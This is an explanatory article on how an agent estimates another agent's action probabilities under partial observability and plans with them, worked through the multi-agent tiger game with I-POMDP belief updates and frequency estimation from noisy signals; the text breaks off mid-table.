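# Estimating Other Agents' Action Probabilities under Partial Observability and Planning with the Estimates

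## What is being estimated, and what hides it?

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it perceives, such as a robot, a trading program or a card player. Agents often have to plan while seeing only part of a world that other agents are also changing. *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2025) gives drone management, object search and traffic control as examples. A drone searching one side of a hill for a lost walker cannot see the drone on the far side, yet the best place to fly next depends on where that second drone is looking. The first drone has to guess what the second will do, and a useful guess assigns a probability to each action the second might take.

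From here on, i is the planning agent and j is the other agent, whose actions i must predict. Agent j's action distribution gives the probability that j takes each available action in a given situation. Agent i estimates this distribution and then plays a best response, meaning whatever earns i the most against it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, describe this approach as subjective because i reasons from its own point of view. Game theorists more often look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies (rules for choosing actions) in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. But a game can have several equilibria, and an equilibrium gives i no guidance once j deviates from it. In research on cooperative teams, all the agents share one reward, and a central planner computes a joint plan before play starts and gives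 each agent its part.

### Acting on a belief

The standard model of a single agent in a partly hidden world is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which came out of operations research. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) explained it to artificial intelligence researchers in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, using the example of a robot finding its way around an office building. The robot sometimes overshoots when it turns, and its sensors sometimes register a corridor as a corner. A POMDP has the following parts.

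- The state $s$ is everything about the world that bears on what happens next, such as the robot's position.
- An action $a$ can change the state, though not always reliably. $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- An observation $o$ is what the agent perceives after acting. $O(s',a,o)$ is the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$.
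- The reward $R(s,a)$ is a number that measures how good or bad it is for the agent to take action $a$ in state $s$.
- The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards, so that a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, reads $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step.

The agent's aim is the largest expected sum of discounted rewards. If it could see the state, its policy could simply map states to actions. Since it cannot, it has to rely on its history, meaning everything it has done and perceived so far, and that record keeps growing. A belief does the same job in a fixed amount of space. It is a probability distribution over the states, and after each action and observation Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$ into a new one, $b'$:

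$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum is a prediction based on the old belief and the possible effects of the action. Multiplying by $O$ corrects the prediction by giving more weight to the states in which the observation was likely. Dividing by the denominator, which is the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

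Kaelbling and colleagues point out that an agent with a properly computed belief needs no further detail of its past, because none would improve its estimate of the state or raise its expected reward. The most probable state alone is a poor substitute for the belief, because a lost robot, for example, may do better to stop and look for a landmark than to act on its best guess.

### The tiger game

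Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the model with a small problem. A player stands before two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. At each step the player can open either door or listen. The reward is 10 for finding the prize, -100 for finding the tiger, and -1 for listening. Listening produces a growl from the tiger's side with probability 0.85 and from the other side with probability 0.15. After a door is opened, the tiger is placed behind one of the two doors at random, and play continues.

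Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi add a second player with the same three actions, and the two move at the same time. Agent i's payoffs depend only on the tiger's position and on i's own action, so j never costs or earns i anything directly. What j can do is move the tiger, because a door opened by either player triggers the random placement. To give i some evidence of this, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also added creaking doors. Along with the growl, a listening i hears a creak from the left, a creak from the right, or silence, with these probabilities:

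| What j does | Creak left | Creak right | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| opens the left door | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| opens the right door | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| listens | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Errors in the growl and in the creak are independent, so i hears both correctly with probability 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765. This holds only while i listens. If i opens a door, it hears one of the six combinations at random and learns nothing from it. The growl comes from the tiger's position after both players have moved. If j has just opened a door, the growl i hears is about the tiger's new position, and the growls i heard earlier are useless.

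A different two-agent tiger game is common in the literature, and its numbers do not apply here. *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014) describes this team version, which comes from Nair and colleagues. It has no creaks, and it encourages coordination with a reward of 20 if both players open the safe door and 9 if one opens it while the other listens.

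The easiest decision to work out is the one at the last step, when information has no further use. Let $p$ be i's belief that the tiger is behind the left door. Opening the right door then has an expected payoff of

$$10p - 100(1-p) = 110p - 100$$

and listening has a payoff of −1. Opening is better when $110p - 100 > -1$, which means $p > 0.9$. By symmetry, i should open the left door only when $p$ is below 0.1. Anywhere in between it should listen, even though the sound can no longer help, simply because listening is cheap. A player with no idea where the tiger is would expect to lose 45 by opening a door.

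One growl is therefore not enough. Starting from 0.5, a growl from the left raises the belief to 0.85, where opening the right door still loses 6.5 on average. A second growl from the left, with no door opened in between, raises it to about 0.970, and opening the right door then gains about 6.7 on average. The threshold of 0.9 applies only at the last step. With two steps left, Kaelbling and colleagues found that a lone player should listen whatever it believes, because opening a door would leave it at the final step with no information about the tiger.

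### What i cannot see

Partial observability can hide the state of the world and the other agent's actions and observations. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) compares several games that differ in what they hide. Chess players see the whole board and every move. Poker players see each other's bets but not each other's cards, so they can't see part of the state or the private information an opponent acts on. In robot soccer, the sensors are also noisy, and a robot may have to infer from the ball's movement that one opponent passed to another.

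In the tiger game, agent i cannot see the tiger, j's moves or what j hears. Creaks are i's only direct evidence of j's moves. Suppose both agents start with no information and both listen, and i hears a growl from the left. The probability that j also heard a growl from the left is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745. Agent j will act on what it heard, and if i assumed that j heard the same growl, i would be wrong about a quarter of the time.

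### Conditional on what?

"The probability that j opens the left door" is ambiguous until we specify what it is conditional on. It could be the overall frequency $P(a_j)$, the share of all j's moves that open the left door. Albrecht and Stone treat this as the archetype of action prediction, as in classical fictitious play, where each player models the other by the average frequencies of its past actions. It could also be conditional on the state of the world, $\pi_j(a_j \mid s)$, which is natural when j can see the state. Or it could be conditional on j's own history of actions and observations, $\pi_j(a_j \mid h_j)$. Murphy defines policies over such histories when agents observe the world only partially, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi likewise represent j by a function from its observation histories to action distributions.

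These can be very different numbers for the same agent. Suppose i only listens, while j follows the rule that Kaelbling and colleagues found best for a lone player in an endless discounted game: listen until the tiger has growled twice more on one side than on the other, then open the opposite door. Any two growls after a fresh start either agree, with probability 0.745, and send j to a door, or cancel out. So j listens about 2.7 times for every door it opens, and it avoids the tiger 97 per cent of the time. That gives the following distributions:

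| Conditional on | Open left | Listen | Open right |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (overall frequency) | 0.136 | 0.729 | 0.136 |
| state: tiger behind the left door | 0.008 | 0.729 | 0.263 |
| j's history: growls from the left lead by two | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| j's history: neither side leads by two | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the rows for j's history, j's action is certain. The randomness in the upper rows comes entirely from averaging over the growls that j might have heard, so these averages depend on how accurately j hears. Kaelbling and colleagues calculate that the best rule would require a lead of five growls if hearing were only 65 per cent accurate. Both upper rows would then change. The averages can also mislead at a particular moment. Just after opening a door, j is certain to listen for the next two steps, but the overall frequency gives a 27 per cent chance of another opening at each step.

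Unfortunately, i cannot look up the right row, because j's history is out of its sight. What i can do is average over the histories that j may have had, each weighted by its probability given i's own history $h_i$:

$$P(a_j \mid h_i) = \sum_{h_j} P(h_j \mid h_i)\,\pi_j(a_j \mid h_j)$$

Agent i needs this estimate for planning. When both agents see everything, as in chess, their histories are the same, so i has nothing to average over. In the tiger game, both factors are uncertain. Agent i may not know j's policy, and even if it did, it would have to work out what j has probably heard.

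### The other agent as noise

The simplest treatment avoids the problem. Agent i settles on one fixed action distribution for j and folds it into the transition probabilities, as though some random process in the building opened doors from time to time:

$$T_i(s,a_i,s') = \sum_{a_j} P(a_j)\,T(s,a_i,a_j,s')$$

Treating the other agent as noise leaves an ordinary single-agent POMDP, so any method for solving POMDPs applies. In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014) call it a strong assumption that noise can adequately represent the other agent.

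For the tiger game, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi use a probability of 0.1 for each door and 0.8 for listening, which follows from the threshold above. If i has no information about j's belief and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then when j has one step left, its belief is below 0.1 with probability 0.1 and above 0.9 with probability 0.1. As long as i listens, the tiger stays where it is with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 and changes sides with probability 0.1.

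One effect is that evidence loses value. After a first growl from the left, i's belief is 0.85 as before. But the tiger may move before the next growl, so the prediction step lowers the belief to 0.78, and a second growl from the left raises it only to 0.953, compared with 0.970 for a lone player. The expected payoff from opening the right door falls from about 6.7 to 4.8. i's belief can never exceed roughly 0.977, however many growls agree.

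Some of this caution is justified, since j might have opened a door. But i discounts the growls it heard earlier by the same amount whatever it hears from the doors. In a single-agent POMDP, the observation depends only on the new state and i's own action, so nothing connects a creak to the random placement of the tiger. After silence, i should be more confident that its earlier growls still count, and after a creak it should suspect that it needs to start again. When j is treated as noise, neither observation affects i's belief about the tiger. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi found that the values with and without noise are identical with one step left. The losses appear over longer horizons, where plans depend on combining evidence from several growls.

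The noise treatment also prevents i from learning about j. The distribution over j's actions is part of the fixed transition model, so i's estimate is the same after a hundred steps as it was at the start, however regular j's habits turn out to be. Murphy notes that other agents' policies often change over time, in which case even an average that was once correct goes out of date. In a three-step example from Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, i instead keeps track of what j probably believes. With two steps left, i predicts that j will listen with probability 0.966, open the left door with probability 0.009 and open the right door with probability 0.025. Under the noise treatment, i would still predict 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

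## How do the estimated probabilities enter the belief update and the choice of action?

An agent that treats j as noise cannot use a creak to work out which move j made. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi solve this with the interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, a POMDP whose hidden state includes a model of the other agent as well as the state of the world. In the tiger game, i's belief then covers both the tiger's location and j's belief about that location.

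### Putting j into the hidden state

An I-POMDP for agent $i$ is a tuple $\langle IS_i, A, T_i, \Omega_i, O_i, R_i \rangle$. Each interactive state in $IS_i = S \times M_j$ pairs a world state $s$ with a model $m_j$ of the other agent. The set $A$ contains pairs of actions, one for each agent, and $\Omega_i$ contains $i$'s possible observations. The transition probabilities $T_i$, observation probabilities $O_i$ and rewards $R_i$ play the same roles as in a POMDP, except that they depend on both agents' actions.

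A model consists of j's history so far, a function that turns histories into action distributions, and the probabilities with which j perceives things. Every model therefore yields a distribution $P(a_j \mid m_j)$. To estimate what j will do next, i averages these distributions, weighted by its belief:

$$P(a_j \mid b_i) = \sum_{s,\,m_j} b_i(s,m_j)\,P(a_j \mid m_j)$$

A behavioural model predicts j's actions without assuming that j has goals or beliefs. The simplest one gives every action the same probability. A more capable one, the finite-state controller, has a limited number of memory nodes, each with its own action distribution, and moves between them according to what j does and perceives. An intentional model includes j's belief and what Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call a frame, which consists of j's available actions, its rewards, its senses, its understanding of how the world changes,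 and how it weighs rewards over time. To predict j's action with an intentional model, i solves j's decision problem and assigns probability 1 to the best action, or divides it among the best actions if several are equally good.

In the tiger example, agent i knows agent j's frame and is unsure only about j's belief. Each model of j is therefore a single number, the probability j assigns to the tiger being on the left.

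The framework assumes that an agent can neither change nor observe another agent's model directly. The first restriction rules out what Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call "mind control", so i can influence j's beliefs only by changing something that j perceives. The second means that i has to infer j's beliefs and preferences. These assumptions simplify the definitions, because $T_i$ only has to describe how the physical state changes, and $O_i$ only has to link i's observations to the physical state and the two agents' actions. If one agent can affect how well another perceives, for example by switching off a light, the physical state has to include the light.

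### Prediction and correction

After acting and observing, i has to update its belief about the world and about j. The update has two steps. In the prediction step, i works out separately, for each action $a_j$ that j might have taken, where things would now stand:

$$\hat b_{a_j}(s',m_j') = \sum_{s,\,m_j} b_i(s,m_j)\,P(a_j \mid m_j)\,T_i(s,a_i,a_j,s') \sum_{o_j} O_j(s',a_i,a_j,o_j)\,\tau(m_j,a_j,o_j,m_j')$$

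The terms have the following meanings.

- $b_i(s,m_j)$ is i's old belief in a state of the world and a model of j.
- $P(a_j \mid m_j)$ is the probability that an agent fitting this model takes action $a_j$.
- $T_i(s,a_i,a_j,s')$ is the probability that the two actions lead to the new state $s'$.
- $O_j(s',a_i,a_j,o_j)$ is the probability that j then perceives $o_j$. Agent i never learns what j perceived, so it sums over the possibilities.
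- $\tau(m_j,a_j,o_j,m_j')$ is 1 if acting and perceiving in this way would turn the model $m_j$ into $m_j'$, and 0 otherwise.

In the correction step, i brings in its own observation $o_i$:

$$b_i'(s',m_j') = \beta \sum_{a_j} O_i(s',a_i,a_j,o_i)\,\hat b_{a_j}(s',m_j')$$

Here $\beta$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Each action of j is a possible explanation of what i has just perceived, and it gets more weight if j was likely to take it and if it makes the observation likely. The estimated action distribution first matters in this weighting. An agent that treats j as noise sums over $a_j$ too early, in the prediction step, so it can't compare these explanations when the observation arrives.

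A simple case from Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrates the two steps. Agent i has no information about where the tiger is and knows that j has none either. An uninformed j will certainly listen, and the growl it hears will move its belief to 0.85 or 0.15. Agent i also listens, and hears a growl from the left and no creak. The table gives i's belief over the four possible combinations, with the corrected figures calculated from the game's observation probabilities.

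| Tiger | j's belief in "left" | After prediction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

Hearing one growl changes i's beliefs about both the tiger and j. The first two rows add up to 0.85, i's new belief that the tiger is on the left. The rows in which j's belief is 0.85 add up to 0.745, the probability i now assigns to j having heard a growl from the left too.

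Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi prove that this belief, like the belief in a POMDP, can replace i's whole history. The form of $\tau$ depends on the kind of model. With a finite-state controller, $\tau$ moves the controller to its next node. Panella and Gmytrasiewicz (2017), in *Interactive POMDPs with finite-state models of other agents*, combine the world state, j's controller and j's current node into one hidden state, and point out that this makes the problem an ordinary POMDP with a larger state. With an intentional model, $\tau$ runs j's belief update inside i's. If j also models i, that update requires a further update of i's beliefs, and so on down to a level at which an agent has no model of the other, as Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz describe.

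### The value of an action

The value of a belief is the most that i can expect to earn from it:

$$U(b_i) = \max_{a_i} \Big\{ \sum_{s,\,m_j} b_i(s,m_j) \sum_{a_j} P(a_j \mid m_j)\,R_i(s,a_i,a_j) + \gamma \sum_{o_i} P(o_i \mid a_i,b_i)\,U(b_i') \Big\}$$

The distribution over j's actions affects the value of i's action in two ways. It appears explicitly in the expected immediate reward, because i's reward may depend on what j does at the same moment. It also affects the future value, because j's action changes what i is likely to observe next and i's updated belief $b_i'$.

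In the standard two-agent tiger game the immediate reward ignores j. Panella and Gmytrasiewicz also use a version in which it does not: finding the prize pays 50 instead of 10 if both agents open the same door together. Suppose i believes with probability $p$ that the tiger is on the left, and thinks that in this case j will open the right door with probability $q$. At the last step, opening the right door beats listening when

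$$p\,(10 + 40q) - 100(1-p) > -1, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{99}{110+40q}$$

The threshold is the usual 0.9 if j will certainly not open the right door, 0.76 if j has an even chance of opening it, and 0.66 if j will certainly open it. So an estimate of j's action can change i's decision even when i learns nothing new about the tiger.

### How the prediction changes over three steps

In the standard game, the estimated probabilities affect i's choice of action only through the future term. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi give an example with three steps remaining, in which i knows nothing about the tiger's location or j's belief, so it spreads its probability evenly over every belief j might hold. It listens and hears a growl from the left but no sound from j. Its belief in "tiger left" rises to 0.85. The silence suggests that j also listened, in which case j probably heard the same growl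 and shifted its belief towards "left" too.

Agent i now solves j's decision problem for each belief that j may hold, and predicts that j will open the left door with probability 0.009, listen with probability 0.966 and open the right door with probability 0.025. These probabilities differ from the fixed 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for two reasons. With two steps left, j can still benefit from hearing another growl, so it opens a door only if it is already very confident. It is also almost three times as likely to open the right door as the left one, because it has probably heard a growl from the left.

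Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the resulting value functions, which give i's expected payoff for every belief about the tiger, with those of an agent that treats j as noise. With one step left, the value functions are identical, because j's last move cannot affect i's payoff. With two steps left, the I-POMDP has the higher value because i knows that j will behave differently with two steps left than with one. With three steps left, the advantage grows, since i now also gains from tracking how j's belief changes. Even then, i expects less than it would if it were playing alone.

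The game's numbers make it possible to see where the gain comes from. Take i at the point where the trace stops, with a belief of 0.85 and two steps left. Its best move is to listen and then open the right door if it is confident enough. Without discounting, i expects the following total payoff over the two steps:

| How i accounts for j | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| there is no second player | 3.72 |
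| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1, ignoring creaks | 2.03 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1, using creaks | 2.09 |
| 0.009, 0.966, 0.025, using creaks | 3.43 |

Listening for creaks adds very little by itself. Nearly all the gain comes from predicting that j will probably leave the doors alone, which means the growl i heard earlier is still useful evidence. However, each figure is the value i expects if its estimate of j's behaviour is right. If j opened a door one time in five, an agent expecting 3.43 would be too optimistic. Each published value function likewise depends on its own model of j's behaviour being right, so the functions do not measure how two agents would fare against the same opponent.

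### One creak, two conclusions

Suppose i, still at 0.85 with two steps left, listens again and this time hears a growl and a creak, both from the left. Either j has opened the left door, or i has misheard. The creak is a fairly reliable signal, but how i should interpret it also depends on how likely j was to open that door.

If j listened, the tiger has not moved, so the new growl agrees with the last one with probability 0.745, and the false creak has probability 0.05. Their product is about 0.037. If j opened a door, the tiger's position is random and a growl from either side is equally likely. The growl and the creak together then have probability 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45 if j opened the left door, and 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 if it opened the right one. Multiplying these by the estimated action probabilities, and rescaling so that they add up to one, gives i's view of what j has just done:

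| What j did | Probability of the sounds | First estimate: before | After | Second estimate: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| opened left | 0.450 | 0.100 | 0.58 | 0.009 | 0.10 |
| listened | 0.037 | 0.800 | 0.39 | 0.966 | 0.88 |
| opened right | 0.025 | 0.100 | 0.03 | 0.025 | 0.02 |

Under the first estimate, the creak probably means that j opened the left door. Under the second, it is probably a false alarm.

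The belief about the tiger follows from this. If j listened, both of i's growls count, and the tiger is on the left with probability 0.970. If j opened either door, only the latest growl counts, and the probability is 0.85. The new belief is an average of the two, weighted by the probability that j listened:

$$\text{first estimate:}\quad 0.386 \times 0.970 + 0.614 \times 0.85 \approx 0.896$$

$$\text{second estimate:}\quad 0.884 \times 0.970 + 0.116 \times 0.85 \approx 0.956$$

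Agent i has one step left, and the threshold for opening the right door is 0.9. With the first estimate, i expects to lose 1.4 by opening the door and 1 by listening, so it listens. With the second, it expects to gain 5.2 by opening, so it opens. In both cases, i has heard the same sounds and started with the same belief about the tiger. If the second estimate is correct, using the first lowers i's expected reward by about 6 points. However, a small change in the first estimate would change the decision. If i thinks j is equally likely to open either door, i switches from listening to opening when the probability of each falls to about 0.09, just below the first estimate of 0.1.

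The side the creak comes from also matters under the second estimate. A creak from the right would have led to 0.941 instead of 0.956, because j was more likely to open the right door and i should therefore give more weight to a creak from there. Under the first estimate, a creak from the right would have led to the same 0.896.

A creak is more informative when it comes earlier. In the three-step game, i may begin with a fairly strong belief about the tiger's location, listen, and hear a creak while it still knows nothing about what j believes. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi found that i may then open either door, even the one it would initially have avoided. The creak suggests that j has opened a door and the tiger has been randomly placed again, so i's initial belief no longer counts for much. It also suggests that j is now as ignorant as i and won't open a door in the next two steps. The growl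 i heard with the creak still counts, so one more from the same side is enough for i to open a door.

### Learning about the world from what j does

The creak calculation treats j's choice as unrelated to where the tiger was, although j is more likely to open the right door when the tiger is on the left. Including this link would change i's new belief by less than 0.001, because the random placement makes anything j's choice revealed about the tiger's position outdated.

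If the tiger tends to stay put, j's choice becomes valuable evidence. Agent j has heard growls that i has not, and its action depends on them. By Bayes' rule, seeing j take action $a_j$ changes i's belief about the state as follows:

$$P(s \mid a_j) \propto P(s) \sum_{h_j} P(h_j \mid s)\,\pi_j(a_j \mid h_j)$$

The sum is the probability that j would act this way if the world were in state $s$. If j's history does not depend on the state, or if j acts the same way whatever it has perceived, the sum is the same for every state and i learns nothing about the state from j's action.

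Doshi, Zeng and Chen, in *Graphical Models for Interactive POMDPs*, studied a tiger game in which the tiger stays where it is with probability 0.95 after a door opens. Agent i hears growls correctly only 65 per cent of the time but hears creaks correctly 95 per cent of the time, and it knows that j hears growls correctly 95 per cent of the time. It also believes that j has the same preferences. In the best three-step plan, i follows j to the door that j has just opened if the growls i hears support that choice. When the growls i heard were completely uninformative, i followed j whatever growls it heard.

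Panella and Gmytrasiewicz tested a similar game, with hearing accuracies of 0.7 for i and 0.96 for j. Creaks are always correct, and the tiger stays put with probability 0.96 after a door opens. A single growl is enough for j to open a door, whereas i on its own waits until one side leads by five growls. Suppose neither agent knows anything at first, and j listens once and then opens the door on the right. Leaving aside its own growls, i can conclude that the tiger is now on the left with probability 0.96 × 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.923. One creak has therefore raised i's belief above the last-step threshold of 0.9, whereas one growl would have raised it only to 0.7. If i hears a growl from the right along with the creak, its belief drops to 0.837 and it should keep listening. This matches the conditional following that Doshi and colleagues found.

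In Panella and Gmytrasiewicz's experiment, agent i learned a finite-state controller for agent j from the growls and creaks that i heard, without being told j's preferences. i's rewards then rose considerably, although its observations were as noisy as before. The learned controller captured the connection between j's actions and the growls, which was enough for i to locate the tiger more accurately.

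Researchers on automated driving use the same kind of inference to estimate what is in parts of the road that a car cannot see. *People as Sensors* (2017) introduced the idea with a pedestrian who is hidden from one car but visible to another driver. For a camera or laser scanner, a sensor model gives the probability of each reading in each situation. For a human driver, the sensor model is the distribution of actions given the situation, and the researchers collected data for it by having people drive in a simulator with pedestrians. *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (2021) applies the idea to a map divided into small cells. Each hidden cell starts with a 0.5 probability of being occupied, and a neural network revises this by using each visible driver's behaviour to estimate what lies ahead of that driver. According to *Learning A Unified Risk Map for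 Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026), other researchers build updates of agents' intentions into a POMDP planner, but such specialised planners are not always easy to integrate into more general driving systems.

How much an action reveals depends on what else could explain it. In one traffic scenario from *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025), a car is waiting to join a main road, and a building blocks its view to the right. A vehicle coming from the left stops for a long time. It does not seem to be about to turn, and nothing has emerged from behind the building, so the waiting car infers that a hidden vehicle is blocking the other's path and uses the gap to turn left. If the stopped vehicle had been about to turn, its stop would have been much weaker evidence of an obstruction.

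When i is unsure of both j's goal and j's beliefs, it therefore has to infer them together. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) does this by assuming that an agent with belief $b$ and goal $g$ chooses an action with probability

$$P(a \mid b,g) = \frac{\exp(-\beta\,\hat Q_g(b,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(-\beta\,\hat Q_g(b,a'))}$$

In this formula, $\hat Q_g(b,a)$ is the estimated cost of reaching the goal by the best plan that begins with action $a$, and $\beta$ controls how consistently the agent chooses the lowest-cost action. Bayes' rule then turns a series of observed actions into a joint distribution over the agent's goals and beliefs. In the tiger game, an agent that wanted to meet the tiger would open the opposite door from one that wanted the prize, even if both had heard the same growls. Agent i could not tell what an opened door implies without some idea of agent j's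 goal or experience of how j's moves relate to the growls.

Agent i can also take j's evidence into account before j acts. In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025), the planning agent goes through the actions the other agent may take, computes how each would change that agent's beliefs, and uses that change as evidence in its own planning. In an exact Bayesian calculation, predicting an action cannot shift i's belief about the world, because the prediction rests on what i already believes. The beliefs i expects to hold after j acts, averaged over j's possible actions, equal its current belief. But i can foresee that j's action will be informative, and may listen for a step to find out what j does. The value equation includes this benefit because it values each action by the beliefs that may follow from it.

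An agent that knows another is copying it can exploit this. Doshi and colleagues constructed a game in which the tiger never moves and j's payoff is its usual reward minus i's. Agent j is 99 per cent sure that the tiger is behind the right door. Agent i wrongly believes that j has friendly aims, and copies whichever door j opened last. In one of j's two optimal plans, j first opens the right door, for an expected payoff of −97.9. It then opens the left door while i copies its first move, opens the right door and meets the tiger. This second step has an expected payoff of 107.8, for a total of 9.9. Agent j expects the same total from opening the left door both times, so deception and honesty are equally good for j here. Agent i's inference from the creak is correct given its model of j, but that model gives j the wrong goals.

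## How can action frequencies be estimated when the actions are not seen?

Agent i can assume j's action probabilities, as in the noise treatment, or derive them by solving j's decision problem. It can also learn them by counting j's actions. Counting is easy when i sees every action, and the methods for hidden actions build on it.

### Counting visible actions

The oldest version is fictitious play, which Albrecht and Stone trace to work by Brown in 1951. Each player predicts the other's next action from the share of past rounds in which the other player took each action. These shares are the maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the probabilities that make the recorded actions most likely. Suppose i could see j, and in 20 rounds j opened the left door twice, listened 15 times and opened the right door three times. Using fictitious play, i would predict that j opens the left door with probability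 0.10, listens with probability 0.75 and opens the right door with probability 0.15.

Short records cause trouble. If j only listens for the first five rounds, the estimate for each door is zero, and an agent that used this estimate in a belief update would treat every creak as a false alarm. The usual remedy is a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over probability vectors. If j opens the left door, listens and opens the right door with probabilities $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$, its density is

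$$p(q_1,q_2,q_3) \propto q_1^{\alpha_1-1}\,q_2^{\alpha_2-1}\,q_3^{\alpha_3-1}$$

Each $\alpha$ is a count. Agent i chooses the starting counts and adds one to the matching count whenever it sees an action. The mean estimate for an action is its count divided by the total. Larger starting counts express a firmer prior opinion, as the same 20 rounds show:

| Starting counts | Counts after 20 rounds | Estimate |
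|---|---|---|
| none (fictitious play) | 2, 15, 3 | 0.100, 0.750, 0.150 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3, 16, 4 | 0.130, 0.696, 0.174 |
| 1, 8, 1 | 3, 23, 4 | 0.100, 0.767, 0.133 |

Ganzfried (2025) points out in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* that if j's probabilities never change, the estimate approaches them as the rounds accumulate. Ganzfried also explains that for a single simultaneous move, i needs only the mean of its distribution over j's probabilities, because any strategy earns the same on average against the distribution as against its mean. Over several moves, using only the mean can fail. Suppose i thinks that j opens the right door either never or 20 per cent of the time, with even odds. The mean is 0.1, but the probability of two openings in a row is 0.02, not the 0.01 obtained by squaring the mean.

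A single set of counts describes only j's average behaviour, so i can keep separate counts for different situations, such as each combination of the last few moves. Albrecht and Stone note that predictions are unreliable if the situations are described in too little detail, but the counts fill up too slowly if there is too much. They report that Jensen and colleagues automated the choice by keeping counts for many subsets of recent events and using whichever subset gave the most certain prediction. Billings and colleagues gave recent observations more weight, in case an opponent's habits changed.

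### When i hears only creaks

In the tiger game, suppose that i listens in every round and counts the sounds, while j chooses afresh each time with the same probabilities. A creak from the left has probability 0.90 if j opened the left door and 0.05 if it did anything else. If j opens that door with probability $q$, the expected frequency of left creaks is therefore

$$f = 0.90\,q + 0.05\,(1-q) = 0.85\,q + 0.05$$

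The same formula connects listening with silence, and the right door with creaks from the right.

| | Left door / left creak | Listening / silence | Right door / right creak |
|---|---|---|---|
| True action distribution | 0.100 | 0.800 | 0.100 |
| Expected frequency of the sound | 0.135 | 0.730 | 0.135 |

If i assumes the sounds are always accurate, it overestimates by 35 per cent how often j opens each door. More rounds do not help, because the estimates converge to the wrong values. A player that never opened a door would seem to open each one in 5 per cent of rounds.

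An error of this size can change a decision. In the earlier case of a growl and a creak from the left, i should open the right door only if it thinks j opens each door with probability below about 0.09. If the true probability is 0.05, opening gains 1.2 on average. But naive counting gives an estimate of 0.0925, so i listens instead and loses 1.

Agent i can remove the bias by turning the formula round:

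$$q = \frac{f - 0.05}{0.85}$$

The correction also magnifies chance fluctuations. If i could see the actions, its estimate of a true probability of 0.1 would have a variance of $0.1 \times 0.9 / n = 0.09/n$ after $n$ rounds. If i only hears creaks, the variance is $0.135 \times 0.865 / (0.85^2\,n) \approx 0.162/n$, so it needs about 1.8 times as many rounds for the same precision. For a standard error of 0.01, i needs 900 rounds if it sees j and about 1,616 if it only hears creaks. In short records, the formula can give impossible estimates. For example, i has a 5.5 per cent chance of hearing no left creak in 20 rounds, which would make the corrected estimate −0.06.

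### When more listening does not help

The correction works because every value of $q$ leads to a different value of $f$. In general, i can recover j's action distribution only if different action distributions produce different distributions of observations. Statisticians call this condition identifiability. Ganzfried uses a version of it to prove convergence in two-player games with hidden information. The most probable estimate converges to the truth if a set of i's strategies can together distinguish all of the opponent's possible strategies, and i uses each strategy in that set in a lasting share of the rounds.

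Poor hearing can break the condition. If creaks have accuracy $c$ and the errors fall equally on the other two sounds, the formula becomes

$$f = \frac{1-c}{2} + \frac{3c-1}{2}\,q$$

At $c = 1/3$ the second term vanishes, and i hears each sound a third of the time whatever j does, so it cannot learn j's action frequencies from the sounds. When the accuracy is just above 1/3, learning is possible but slow. With an accuracy of 0.5, i needs about 35 times as many rounds to estimate a probability of 0.1 as it would if it saw j's actions. If the creaks were always wrong, i would need only 11 times as many, because it could still work backwards from them to j's action frequencies.

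Agent i's own behaviour can also violate the condition. It hears only noise while it opens doors, so it learns nothing about j from those rounds, however many there are. Ganzfried warns that an agent that always plays a best response to its current estimate may never collect the observations it needs. Deciding whether to give up some reward to listen to j is part of i's planning.

Some ambiguities about j's strategy are harmless. *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Nguyen, Seo and Wang, 2026) calls two strategies observationally equivalent if i's observations have the same distribution under both, whatever i does. If these observations include i's own payoff, equivalent strategies have the same best responses. In the tiger game with creaks of accuracy 1/3, for example, i can still estimate how often j opens doors, because two successive growls agree with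 probability 0.745 if j listened in between and 0.5 if j opened a door. Agent i cannot find out which door j prefers, but it loses nothing because either door has the same effect on the tiger.

Not knowing how well it hears is a more serious problem for i. All of these explanations predict creak frequencies of 0.135, 0.730 and 0.135:

| Accuracy of the creaks | Opens left | Listens | Opens right |
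|---|---|---|---|
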